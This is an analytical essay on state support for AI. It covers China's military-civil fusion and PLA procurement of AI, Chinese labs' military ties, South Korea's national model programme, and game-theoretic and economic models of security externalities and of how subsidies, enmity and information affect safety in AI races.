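*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. It is meant to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on the civilian economy and to make the defence sector more competitive. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to a 1978 reform that mostly directed military resources to civilian use, with Deng Xiaoping encouraging military-linked factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion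 in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals appear unchanged.

In procurement, fusion largely means lowering the barriers that kept civilian firms from bidding for military work. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* adds that subsidies and tax incentives encourage technology companies to adapt their products for the military. China's government can also legally compel companies, so a firm that responds to the incentives may know that refusing has consequences.

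To find out who supplies the PLA in practice, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that it published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the awards with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent company's where the ownership was public.

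State-owned defence companies are still the biggest suppliers by value. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars, won 90 contracts. But 243 of the 338 organisations were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Their contracts were much smaller, as the figures for awards with a published value show:

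| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The top supplier in the second group was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives owned part of it afterwards. Civilian universities also sign defence contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public ones for AI-related systems over the two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a network to find and strike targets at sea.

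These numbers have serious limits. The 2,090 awards with a published value total $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military spending are several hundred billion dollars a year. The data exclude classified contracts, which probably include much of the most important work. Some of the companies classed as private almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion caused the pattern. Their data begin sixteen years after Hu introduced the policy, so they include no earlier period for comparison. A simpler explanation is that much of the best AI comes from private companies, so any army that wants it has to buy from them, as the Pentagon does without a fusion policy. The contracts are therefore poor evidence that a central plan made civilian firms supply the PLA, although they are good evidence that the firms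 do supply it.

### Do the frontier labs work for the military?

Most of those suppliers are not frontier labs. Triolo wrote in 2026 that there was no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. He contrasted them with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models American defence and intelligence agencies use.

The PLA wants the labs' models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a private lab. Most of the contracts went to private companies. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware firm that builds computing systems on Huawei chips and can work on classified projects. A separate Reuters review, summarised by The Decoder, found several PLA documents that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's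 Qwen. Reuters said in its story in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify all the tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung's institution.

None of this requires DeepSeek's cooperation, because its models are open-weight and a contractor can adapt one and sell the result to the army without telling the company. Chinese military researchers have used American models too. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, a PLA unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train its own model to run inside military networks. Military use of a company's models is therefore not enough to show that the company works for the PLA, whether it is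 OpenAI or DeepSeek.

Some PLA researchers also doubt that the models are ready. Cheung and Lau describe complaints that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles and that the smaller V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

The evidence about Zhipu is harder to dismiss because it involves direct contact with the company. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two House committees found that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They also cited a 2024 notice seeking Zhipu's models for a military office network.

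The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* reports that four of Zhipu's founders worked between 2018 and 2021 on a project that analysed social media and mapped links between people. An institute that Britain's MI5 says has very strong ties to China's main spy agency partly funded the project. The project was worth only 2.94 million yuan (roughly $400,000), and it isn't clear whether the founders knew of those ties. The United States restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in 2025, alleging that it had helped China's military with AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

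In a report quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon makes the broader claim that military-civil fusion ensures "robust, continuous support" for military research from China's commercial AI community. That may be true of iFlytek Digital and Shanxi 100 Trust but not of the frontier labs.

Triolo's contrast still holds in that none of this evidence includes a contract between a Chinese frontier lab and the military on the scale of Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. But his phrase "no evidence" now looks too strong for Zhipu, given the findings the committees published after he wrote. The lack of a known contract is also weaker evidence in China, where a dispute like Anthropic's would be unlikely to reach an open court. For the other labs, the public record suggests that the PLA uses their models but doesn't show how much they help.

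### Central command and the price war

Lin thinks market forces drive China's AI as much as state direction does, and that it is largely a mistake to see Chinese AI as a single project run by Beijing, though the government's tools for steering companies can give that impression. Chinese commentators call the resulting competition *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gains.

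China's best AI labs compete on price and for researchers, which a government running a single national project would have little reason to allow. In May 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions.

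Much of the rivalry comes from the state. More than thirty provincial governments back their own AI companies, each hoping to produce the next DeepSeek. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions, rather than national security, as the reason for its investments. China can have both heavy government funding and fierce competition because many governments provide the funding. Yu calls this arrangement "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan for it, that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

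Beijing could try to end the waste by merging labs or giving most of the scarce advanced chips to one or two of them. That might produce a stronger model for a while, but Triolo explains that it could also backfire, because the labs depend on elite engineers who can leave, on open research networks and on customers who show them what works. A lab that lost its best people, or had to satisfy officials before trying a new design, could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. Chinese policy documents on researchers' pay and mobility suggest that Beijing knows this. It faces the same trade-off between control and competence as the Pentagon, but it already has far more control, so it risks losing more competence by tightening it further.

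The price war also does harm, because labs without profits have less to spend on training and become more dependent on state investors. CAISI notes that Zhipu raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, at a market value of $7 billion, and planned a second listing in Shanghai. Labs have some room to resist the state as long as they can turn to private investors. If they lose that funding, Beijing could gain much more influence over them without issuing an order.

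Triolo thinks Beijing would take tougher measures only under unusual pressure, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a vital lab's refusal to follow official guidance. He thinks the most important trigger may be evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, he expects Beijing to tighten licences, require government access and control computing before any seizure.

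### South Korea's national models

South Korea directs its AI companies more openly than China does, though it isn't competing to be a superpower. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build national foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The government gives the teams chips and data, and drops some after periodic reviews. In January 2026 it dropped two, including the team led by Naver Cloud, the AI arm of the country's largest search company. Naver Cloud was dropped because its model relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry wanted models that Korean teams had built themselves.

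South Korea's programme directs what companies build more firmly than anything in AI Plus does. The ministry asked for models that reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, so that Korea would depend less on foreign suppliers. That goal is probably why it has caused little alarm abroad, since a programme that aims to finish slightly behind the leaders gives them little reason to speed up.

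## Security externalities: what one country's programme does to others

A national AI programme that aims to lead the world could weaken a rival, protect an ally and expose every country to its accidents, while one like South Korea's has little effect on anyone else's security. Economists call such an effect an *externality*, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision. A factory that dumps waste in a river imposes a negative externality on the towns downstream, and a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard provides a positive one. Because the factory and the beekeeper have little reason to consider these effects, the towns tend to get too much pollution and the orchard too few bees.

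A *security externality* is a project's effect on the security of people or states that take no part in deciding on it. Political scientists have used the idea mainly to study trade. Trade makes both partners richer, and either can spend the gains on its armed forces. Because a country can welcome this extra strength in an ally but has to worry about it in a rival, Gowa and Mansfield (2013), in *Power Politics and International Trade* (first printed in 1993), concluded that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them. However, Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether alliances affect how much countries trade.

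### Who gains and who loses

A single AI programme can have several security externalities at once, some good and some bad. The table gives examples.

| Who is affected | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | Faces stronger cyberattacks | Can repair its own software once the programme publishes the flaws it finds |
| An ally | Comes to depend on models that its partner can withhold | Has a stronger partner to protect it |
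| Everyone | Suffers from accidents, or from criminals who steal the model | Can copy better methods of preventing accidents |

Some security externalities shift relative power, so that one side gains roughly what the other loses, while others are shared hazards that hurt both sides. For example, a government might pay for a model that finds flaws in software. If its spies use the model to break into a rival's military network, the government gains power relative to the rival. If criminals steal the model and use it to shut down hospitals in both countries, both are worse off.

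A rival country can respond to a shift in power by building its own programme or by trying to hold the other country back. But a second programme does not reduce the hazards both countries share, and may add to them, because there are then two models to steal. To reduce those hazards, even a hostile government might do better to help its rival prevent accidents.

How much each kind of effect matters is open to dispute. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects the main danger from AGI to come from shared hazards. AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or run influence campaigns that destroy public trust. The United States and China might then have a common interest in limiting these abilities, though he thinks the technology's legitimate uses would make cooperation extremely difficult. RAND (2026) makes the related point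 that, in national competition, a country's gain from AI depends on what is left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and failures that spread between systems.

### When a technology is strategic

Governments often justify special support for a technology by calling it strategic, usually without defining the word. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a definition. An asset is strategic if it has important, rivalrous externalities that companies or individual armed services will not handle well alone. They express this as a rough formula:

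Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

*Importance* is the asset's economic or military usefulness. *Externality* refers to the effects that the companies or services making the decisions don't take into account. *Nationalisation* here means the degree to which the effects stay within one nation rather than spreading to its rivals, and does not refer to ownership.

Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset with a zero for any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they have no externality that needs a leader's attention. The experimental fusion reactor ITER is important and far too expensive for one company, but it scores low on nationalisation because its results will spread among the 35 nations in the project. A new brewing method might give one brewer a lasting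 lead but still score low on importance.

The externalities in this formula mostly affect the decision-maker's compatriots. For example, a lab may ignore how much its research would help other industries in the same country. But the more a country keeps such benefits from its rivals, the more those rivals lose in relative power. So a government that follows the formula will tend to pick the programmes most likely to alarm other governments.

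Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which strategic externalities arise. One is the *cumulative* logic, in which early investment or long experience creates barriers that newcomers struggle to overcome. Chinese firms still trailed the best makers of aircraft engines when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite state support, because engines require expensive research and years of practice. In AI, a large online platform can benefit in this way because its users supply data, which improves its models and attracts more users. In military AI, Ding and Dafoe expect lasting leads mainly in complex weapons. A lead in image recognition for reconnaissance would be harder to keep because the technology builds directly on open civilian research.

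In the *infrastructure* logic, a technology benefits so many people that whoever pays for it captures only a fraction of the gains. Germany, for example, had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share its work with the air force. When German radar detected approaching British bombers two days after Britain declared war in 1939, no fighters went up to meet them. Britain quickly built radar into a single air defence system. Ding and Dafoe think this logic matters most for AI, which they compare to electricity. AI could improve almost every industry and military service, but only after decades of other inventions and changes in how organisations work, so private investors would wait a long time for a small share of the benefit.

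The *dependency* logic applies to goods with few suppliers and few substitutes. In the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. The AI equivalents are advanced chips and the machines that make them. American firms had about half the world market for these machines when Ding and Dafoe wrote, which gave Washington some power over China's chip industry. But a ban on sales to China can shift revenue to European and Japanese competitors and erode the American firms' cumulative advantage.

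Their theory supports a national AGI project less strongly than the word "strategic" might suggest. Frontier labs already have strong commercial reasons to train better models, so the externality may be small in model training, the work such a project would take over. It is probably larger in work that the labs neglect, such as protecting model weights from foreign spies, because a theft harms the whole country. Openly published basic research, however useful, does little for a country's relative position.

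Even where an asset is strategic, Ding and Dafoe warn against turning immediately to industrial policy. Cost overruns, lobbying and lost private investment can do more damage than the market failure the policy is meant to fix. In 1986, for example, the US government negotiated limits on imports of machine tools to protect its defence industry. It treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic, although the United States depended heavily on Japan only for some specialised machines. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that had begun to reduce that dependence. A government that directs AI labs could make the same mistake by controlling far more of their work than it needs to.

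### A game between two countries

A simple game shows how two governments can each make a sensible choice and both end up worse off. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates. Two countries decide at the same time whether to fund an AI programme. A programme has these effects:

- It costs the funder 2.
- It brings the funder a civilian benefit of 1.
- It shifts power, which is worth +3 to the funder and −3 to the rival.
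- It creates a hazard that costs each country 0.5.

A country that funds alone gets −2 + 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. Its rival gets −3 − 0.5 = −3.5. If both fund, the power shifts cancel out and each country faces two hazards, so each gets −2 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2. Each pair in the table lists country A's result first, then country B's.

| | B does not fund | B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not fund** | 0, 0 | −3.5, 1.5 |
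| **A funds** | 1.5, −3.5 | −2, −2 |

If A expects B to stay out, A gets 1.5 by funding and 0 by staying out, so it funds. If A expects B to fund, A gets −2 by funding and −3.5 by staying out, so it still funds. B reasons the same way, so both fund and end up with −2, though both would have had 0 if both had stayed out. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Whatever its rival does, a country gains 1.5 by funding a programme, and its rival loses 3.5. Each programme therefore leaves the two countries worse off by 2 in total, but each government still has a reason to fund one because it doesn't have to count the externality, which is its rival's loss.

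A somewhat larger hazard would not stop the two countries from funding their programmes. If each programme's hazard reduced each country's payoff by 1 instead of 0.5, a lone funder would still gain 1, so both would fund and each would end up with −3. They would hold back only if that reduction were above 2. Models of a race to AGI give similar results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. They are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential and systemic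 risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

The result depends even more on the shift in power. Reduce it from 3 to 1 in both directions and a lone funder gets −0.5, so neither country funds. Fearon's doubts that AGI would end nuclear vulnerability support a lower number, at least for military power between nuclear states. (The civilian benefit and any sharing of knowledge could change the outcome too.)

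Neither country in this game responds to the other, so it is not quite an arms race in the strict sense. Each would fund its programme even if it knew its rival never would. For one programme to provoke another, a country must have more reason to fund when its rival does. That happens if a country loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose a lone funder gains only 1 in power while its rival still loses 3. Starting a programme alone now brings −0.5, so neither country wants to go first. But if one does, the other gets −3.5 by staying out and −2 by following, so it follows.

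In this second version, two peaceful governments could go indefinitely without programmes, but a false report that one of them had started a programme could lead both to do so. Whether a national AI programme would provoke a race depends partly on which version is closer to the truth. The first better describes a leader who wants dominance, while the second better describes one who mainly fears being dominated and has much more to gain from reassurance.

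Both versions simplify a great deal by treating each country as a single decision-maker, giving the two countries equal abilities and letting them choose only once. Governments that deal with each other year after year can sometimes sustain restraint by threatening to resume if the other side cheats, provided they can detect cheating. The game also assumes that the country left behind gets nothing from its rival's programme, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that it gains something because it can eventually adopt AGI developed elsewhere.

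### When a subsidy makes the rival retreat

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary trade. In 1983, Barbara Spencer and James Brander modelled two companies from different countries that compete for sales abroad, in an industry with so few firms that the winners earn unusually high profits. Each government first decides how much to subsidise its company's research and development. The companies then choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce.

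A subsidy commits the home company to more research, which will lower its costs and let it sell more. The foreign company then expects less profit and cuts back, so some of its profits move to the subsidising country. Both governments have this incentive, but when both subsidise, the two exporting countries end up worse off than if they had agreed not to.

The analogy with AI is imperfect. In a subsidy war, foreign customers get cheaper goods, whereas two military programmes that cancel each other out may leave nobody better off. More importantly, Spencer and Brander's subsidy benefits the country that grants it because the foreign company retreats. A company that expects to lose money can leave the market, but a state that fears for its security cannot withdraw in the same way and may answer a rival's subsidy with a larger one. Anyone who expects an American AI programme to discourage China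 is in effect assuming that China will respond as the foreign company does in this model.

Even on economic grounds, evidence that AI research benefits the rest of the economy is not enough to justify subsidising it. Leahy and Neary, in *R&D Spillovers and the Case for Industrial Policy in an Open Economy*, find that when companies behave strategically, research benefits that spill over to other companies at home may justify a tax on research rather than a subsidy. They also find that spillovers to foreign companies may justify a subsidy, even if the government cares only about profits at home.

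### Trade in dual-use goods and technology

A government worried about its rival's programme can also try to deprive it of supplies. Alekseev and Lin (2025) ask in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* how heavily a country should tax exports that a foreign military might use. In their example, for each dollar China spends on American chips, roughly 20 cents' worth ends up with its military and roughly 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside electronics. A tax makes chips more expensive for the Chinese military but also raises prices for American buyers. The best tax is higher when military tension is high and lower when China can easily make its own substitutes. If a government can choose only between free trade and a ban, it may choose a ban as the next best option after a tax.

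Alekseev and Lin also simulated a conflict between the United States and China. American export policy had much more effect when other Western countries joined in, while reshipping through third countries halved the effect of trade policy. Industrial policy, which builds up production at home, had five times the impact of trade policy because countries make most of their defence goods themselves. These estimates concern physical goods and may not apply to AI models. If they do, a government seeking a military edge has more reason to fund its own programme than to obstruct its rival's, as in the game described above.

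*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models the decision to share a technology, which works differently from the decision to sell a product. A leading country first decides whether to offer a better dual-use technology to a lagging one. Each country then divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods. If peace holds, each consumes what it has made. If conflict breaks out, all the consumer goods go into a common pool, and each country takes a share in proportion to its weapons.

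A transfer therefore affects the leader in two opposite ways. The laggard can produce more, so there are more consumer goods to share, but both countries also arm more heavily. The second effect dominates when the laggard is so far behind that it puts everything it has into weapons. It does this whenever its technology is below a certain fraction of the leader's:

(1 − *s*) / (3 + *s*)

Here *s* is the probability of peace. The fraction is one third if conflict is certain and one seventh if peace and conflict are equally likely. Below this fraction, a small improvement in the laggard's technology produces only more weapons.

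A large technology transfer can still benefit the leader. Suppose that conflict is certain, that the laggard can absorb the technology completely, and that the leader has resources worth 100. A transfer would make the two countries technological equals and leave the leader with 50. Without one, the leader gets about 64 if the laggard has resources worth 5, so it blocks the transfer. If the laggard has 20, the leader would get only about 42, so it does better to share. Sharing is better for the leader when the laggard's resources exceed one eighth of the leader's.

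Countries below the line are in what Camacho and colleagues call a *low-technology trap*. They stay backward because the leader won't help a potential enemy that would use the help to build weapons. More countries fall into the trap when they have trouble absorbing new technology or when peace is less secure. Some would escape if peace were more secure, but the poorest might resist this because a country that lives by seizing others' output can lose from peace.

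Camacho and colleagues tested these predictions on patents that inventors filed abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a proxy for conflict. Where sanctions were in place, fewer patents went from leaders to laggards when the gap between them was wide or the laggard had little capacity to absorb technology. The pattern fits the theory, but the data do not separate dual-use from civilian inventions, and a wide gap could also discourage patenting for commercial reasons.

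Applied to AI, the model implies that a leader should be more willing to share with a close rival than with a distant one, yet the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, one of the few countries near the frontier. This mismatch probably arises because the laggard in the model can catch up but never overtake, so the leader does not risk falling behind. The model fits poorer countries better. A country with few engineers and data centres might lose access to an AI system that could help its hospitals because the same system could help its army. This is also a security externality, even though the country takes no part in the race.

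### Can a shift in power prevent war?

If a country becomes strong enough to deter an attack, everyone who would have suffered in the war benefits, including the would-be attacker. The analysis so far leaves this out because it treats one country's gain in power as a loss for its rival. In the first version of the game, a lone programme lowers the rival's payoff by 3.5. If the programme also prevented a war that would have lowered the rival's payoff by more than that, the rival would be better off.

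Nuclear weapons are a precedent. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Fearon argues that before the nuclear age, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a major power unless it was allied with another. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Perhaps a lead in AI could similarly protect a country and its allies.

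Sarah Kreps adds that AGI could prevent wars that begin by mistake. She imagines governments using it to forecast the economic effects of sanctions or the chance that a crisis will escalate. If rivals reached similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. Her argument assumes that governments can observe each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power they have. She concedes that if leaders trusted AGI too much, it could reinforce their mistakes.

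The problem with the deterrence argument is that a new source of power deters an attack only once a country has it. Until then, as Karl Mueller warns, a rival that sees it coming may attack first. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine when AGI might lead states to start such a war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, concludes from their work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who convince leaders that AI will change the world may therefore also convince them to attack a rival's programme.

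Mueller suggests that a country try to get through this period safely by hardening or hiding its AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals through transparency or shared technology. These measures can work against each other. Hiding a data centre makes it harder to attack but also makes some of the progress that Kreps's argument relies on less visible. Threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage or cyberattacks if the victim cannot tell who was responsible.

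The deterrence argument seems strongest for allies, who gain protection and have no reason to attack. For a rival, it requires a lead that is large enough to prevent a later war without frightening the rival into starting one now. Fearon's scepticism weakens both sides of the dispute, because if a nuclear rival can still destroy the leader's cities, an AI lead adds little to deterrence and gives the rival little reason to strike first. The rival might still go to great lengths to keep that ability. Fearon suggests that a state facing a greatly improved missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance. The shift in power would then create a shared hazard, because a hidden bomb can be stolen or go off by accident.

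## Models of how state support changes safety in a race

The shared hazard people most often expect from an AI race is an accident caused by haste. The two-country subsidy game left this out, because every programme in it added the same amount of danger. Real developers choose how careful to be, based partly on how close their rivals are. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice. A state can change most of the inputs to these models: the size of the lead, how bad it is to lose, the number of racers, the price of computing power and what each side knows about the other.

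### How careful the leader can afford to be

Most later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model has three main quantities:

- *Capability* (*c*) is how fast a team could go if it took no precautions.
- *Safety* (*s*) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).
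- *Enmity* (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of precaution slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

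Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference between them the lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

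*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

If the leader were more careful than this, the follower would have a reason to overtake. The leader also has no reason to be less careful, because it wins anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. Its safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and the lead divided by enmity:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, for a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, half of 0.6, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Once enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

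### Subsidies, national stakes and mergers

A subsidy affects safety by changing the lead. If enmity is 1 and a government helps the leader extend its lead from 0.3 to 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If another government helps the follower instead and the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.1. Safety is lowest when the help makes the two teams equal. A much larger subsidy that put the follower 0.3 ahead would bring safety back to 0.3.

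National stakes can raise enmity, because a government that expects a rival to use AI against it has much more to fear from losing than a company does. A company that loses to another company loses customers, but its staff and investors may still benefit from the winner's AI. Because safety is the lead divided by enmity, a national programme makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. For example, a programme that extended the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would reduce safety from 0.6 to 0.4.

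Mergers reduce the number of racers. To study this, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, then average the risk over all possible leads. If the maximum is 1 and every team knows every other team's capability, their formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
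| 5 | 67% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. A government that merged five companies into two but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave the risk unchanged at 67 per cent. The risk is this high because maximum capability is set at 1, which makes skipping precautions as useful as the whole range of talent and money. It falls as capability becomes more important. The formula treats a merger as if a team had vanished, but a real merger pools people and chips, so combining two followers could shrink the lead and make the race more dangerous.

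Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that more firms make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would give up the chance of winning without protecting them from a catastrophe.

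In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. A government that wanted to subsidise its labs might therefore do better to reduce their number first.

The same model offers some support for a government project if the project puts safety before speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful, because firms slow down when a rival convincingly commits to moving slowly. However, the stated purpose of the programme that the USCC proposed in 2024 was to race. A foreign government might also doubt that a cautious national project would stay cautious.

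A government could try to lower enmity directly by making defeat less bad for the losers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a *windfall clause* to Armstrong's model. Each firm promises in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes if it wins. If the firms value those causes as much as their own profits and the winner gives away half, enmity is effectively halved. With a lead of 0.3 and initial enmity of 1, this doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

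The winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for firms, which are at least subject to courts, but two rival governments have no court above them.

### Who should get cheap computing power?

Governments can help a lab compete by giving it cheap computing power, as China's state-backed data centres do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model this kind of subsidy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all developers' combined performance, so a developer that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning.

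If *X*p is the computing power spent on performance and *X*s the computing power spent on safety, then

performance = *B* × *X*p^β

safety = *A* × *X*s^α / performance^θ

*Safety* means the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well each kind scales with computing power. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder better systems are to make safe. If θ is negative, they are easier to make safe.

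Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer gets four times as much computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by half. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 40 per cent. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers can change how they divide their computing power, cheaper computing still makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if it is smaller. This is the relevant case when two governments subsidise their own labs by the same amount, because both labs get more computing power and neither gains on the other.

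Subsidising only one developer also changes the lead. In one set of simulations, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves the price. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer is safest because its lead grows and it can spend more on safety, whereas subsidising the weaker one would make the race closer. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is safest.

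Helping the stronger developer backfires when θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster. Both would otherwise have invested a good deal in safety, but a wider gap between them pushes the weaker one to invest less. Helping the weaker developer is better in that case.

A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rival can no longer compete and it has no need to hurry, but a small subsidy can make the race more dangerous. The result for very large subsidies assumes that winning is worth the same however good the system is. A government that wants powerful AI as soon as possible would keep spending on performance even without a rival. The model also leaves out the possibility that a foreign state could subsidize its own lab after seeing it fall hopelessly behind.

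In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, supporting the developer that cares most about safety is often the worse choice for a government. They first define a safety-minded developer as one that believes safety takes a lot of work. Helping that developer is better if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. It can be worse if the two developers' beliefs differ only somewhat. They then define the safety-minded developer as the one that believes a disaster would hurt it more, and find that it is often better to help the less careful developer.

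This happens because the careless developer reacts more strongly to competition. If a government helps the careful developer, the careless one cuts corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to offset the extra danger. If the government helps the careless developer, that developer feels less pressure to hurry, and the careful one still won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

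In practice, governments choose which developers to help mainly by nationality. This might favour the stronger or more careful lab, but only by chance. A subsidy's effect in the model also depends heavily on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions. With two teams, enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both capabilities.

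Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that this ranking depends on luck. In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the state that is behind some chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap))

The gap is the difference between the two states' scores, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 82 per cent if *m* is 5 and almost always if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Armstrong's result, which is 1 or Δ/*e*, whichever is smaller.

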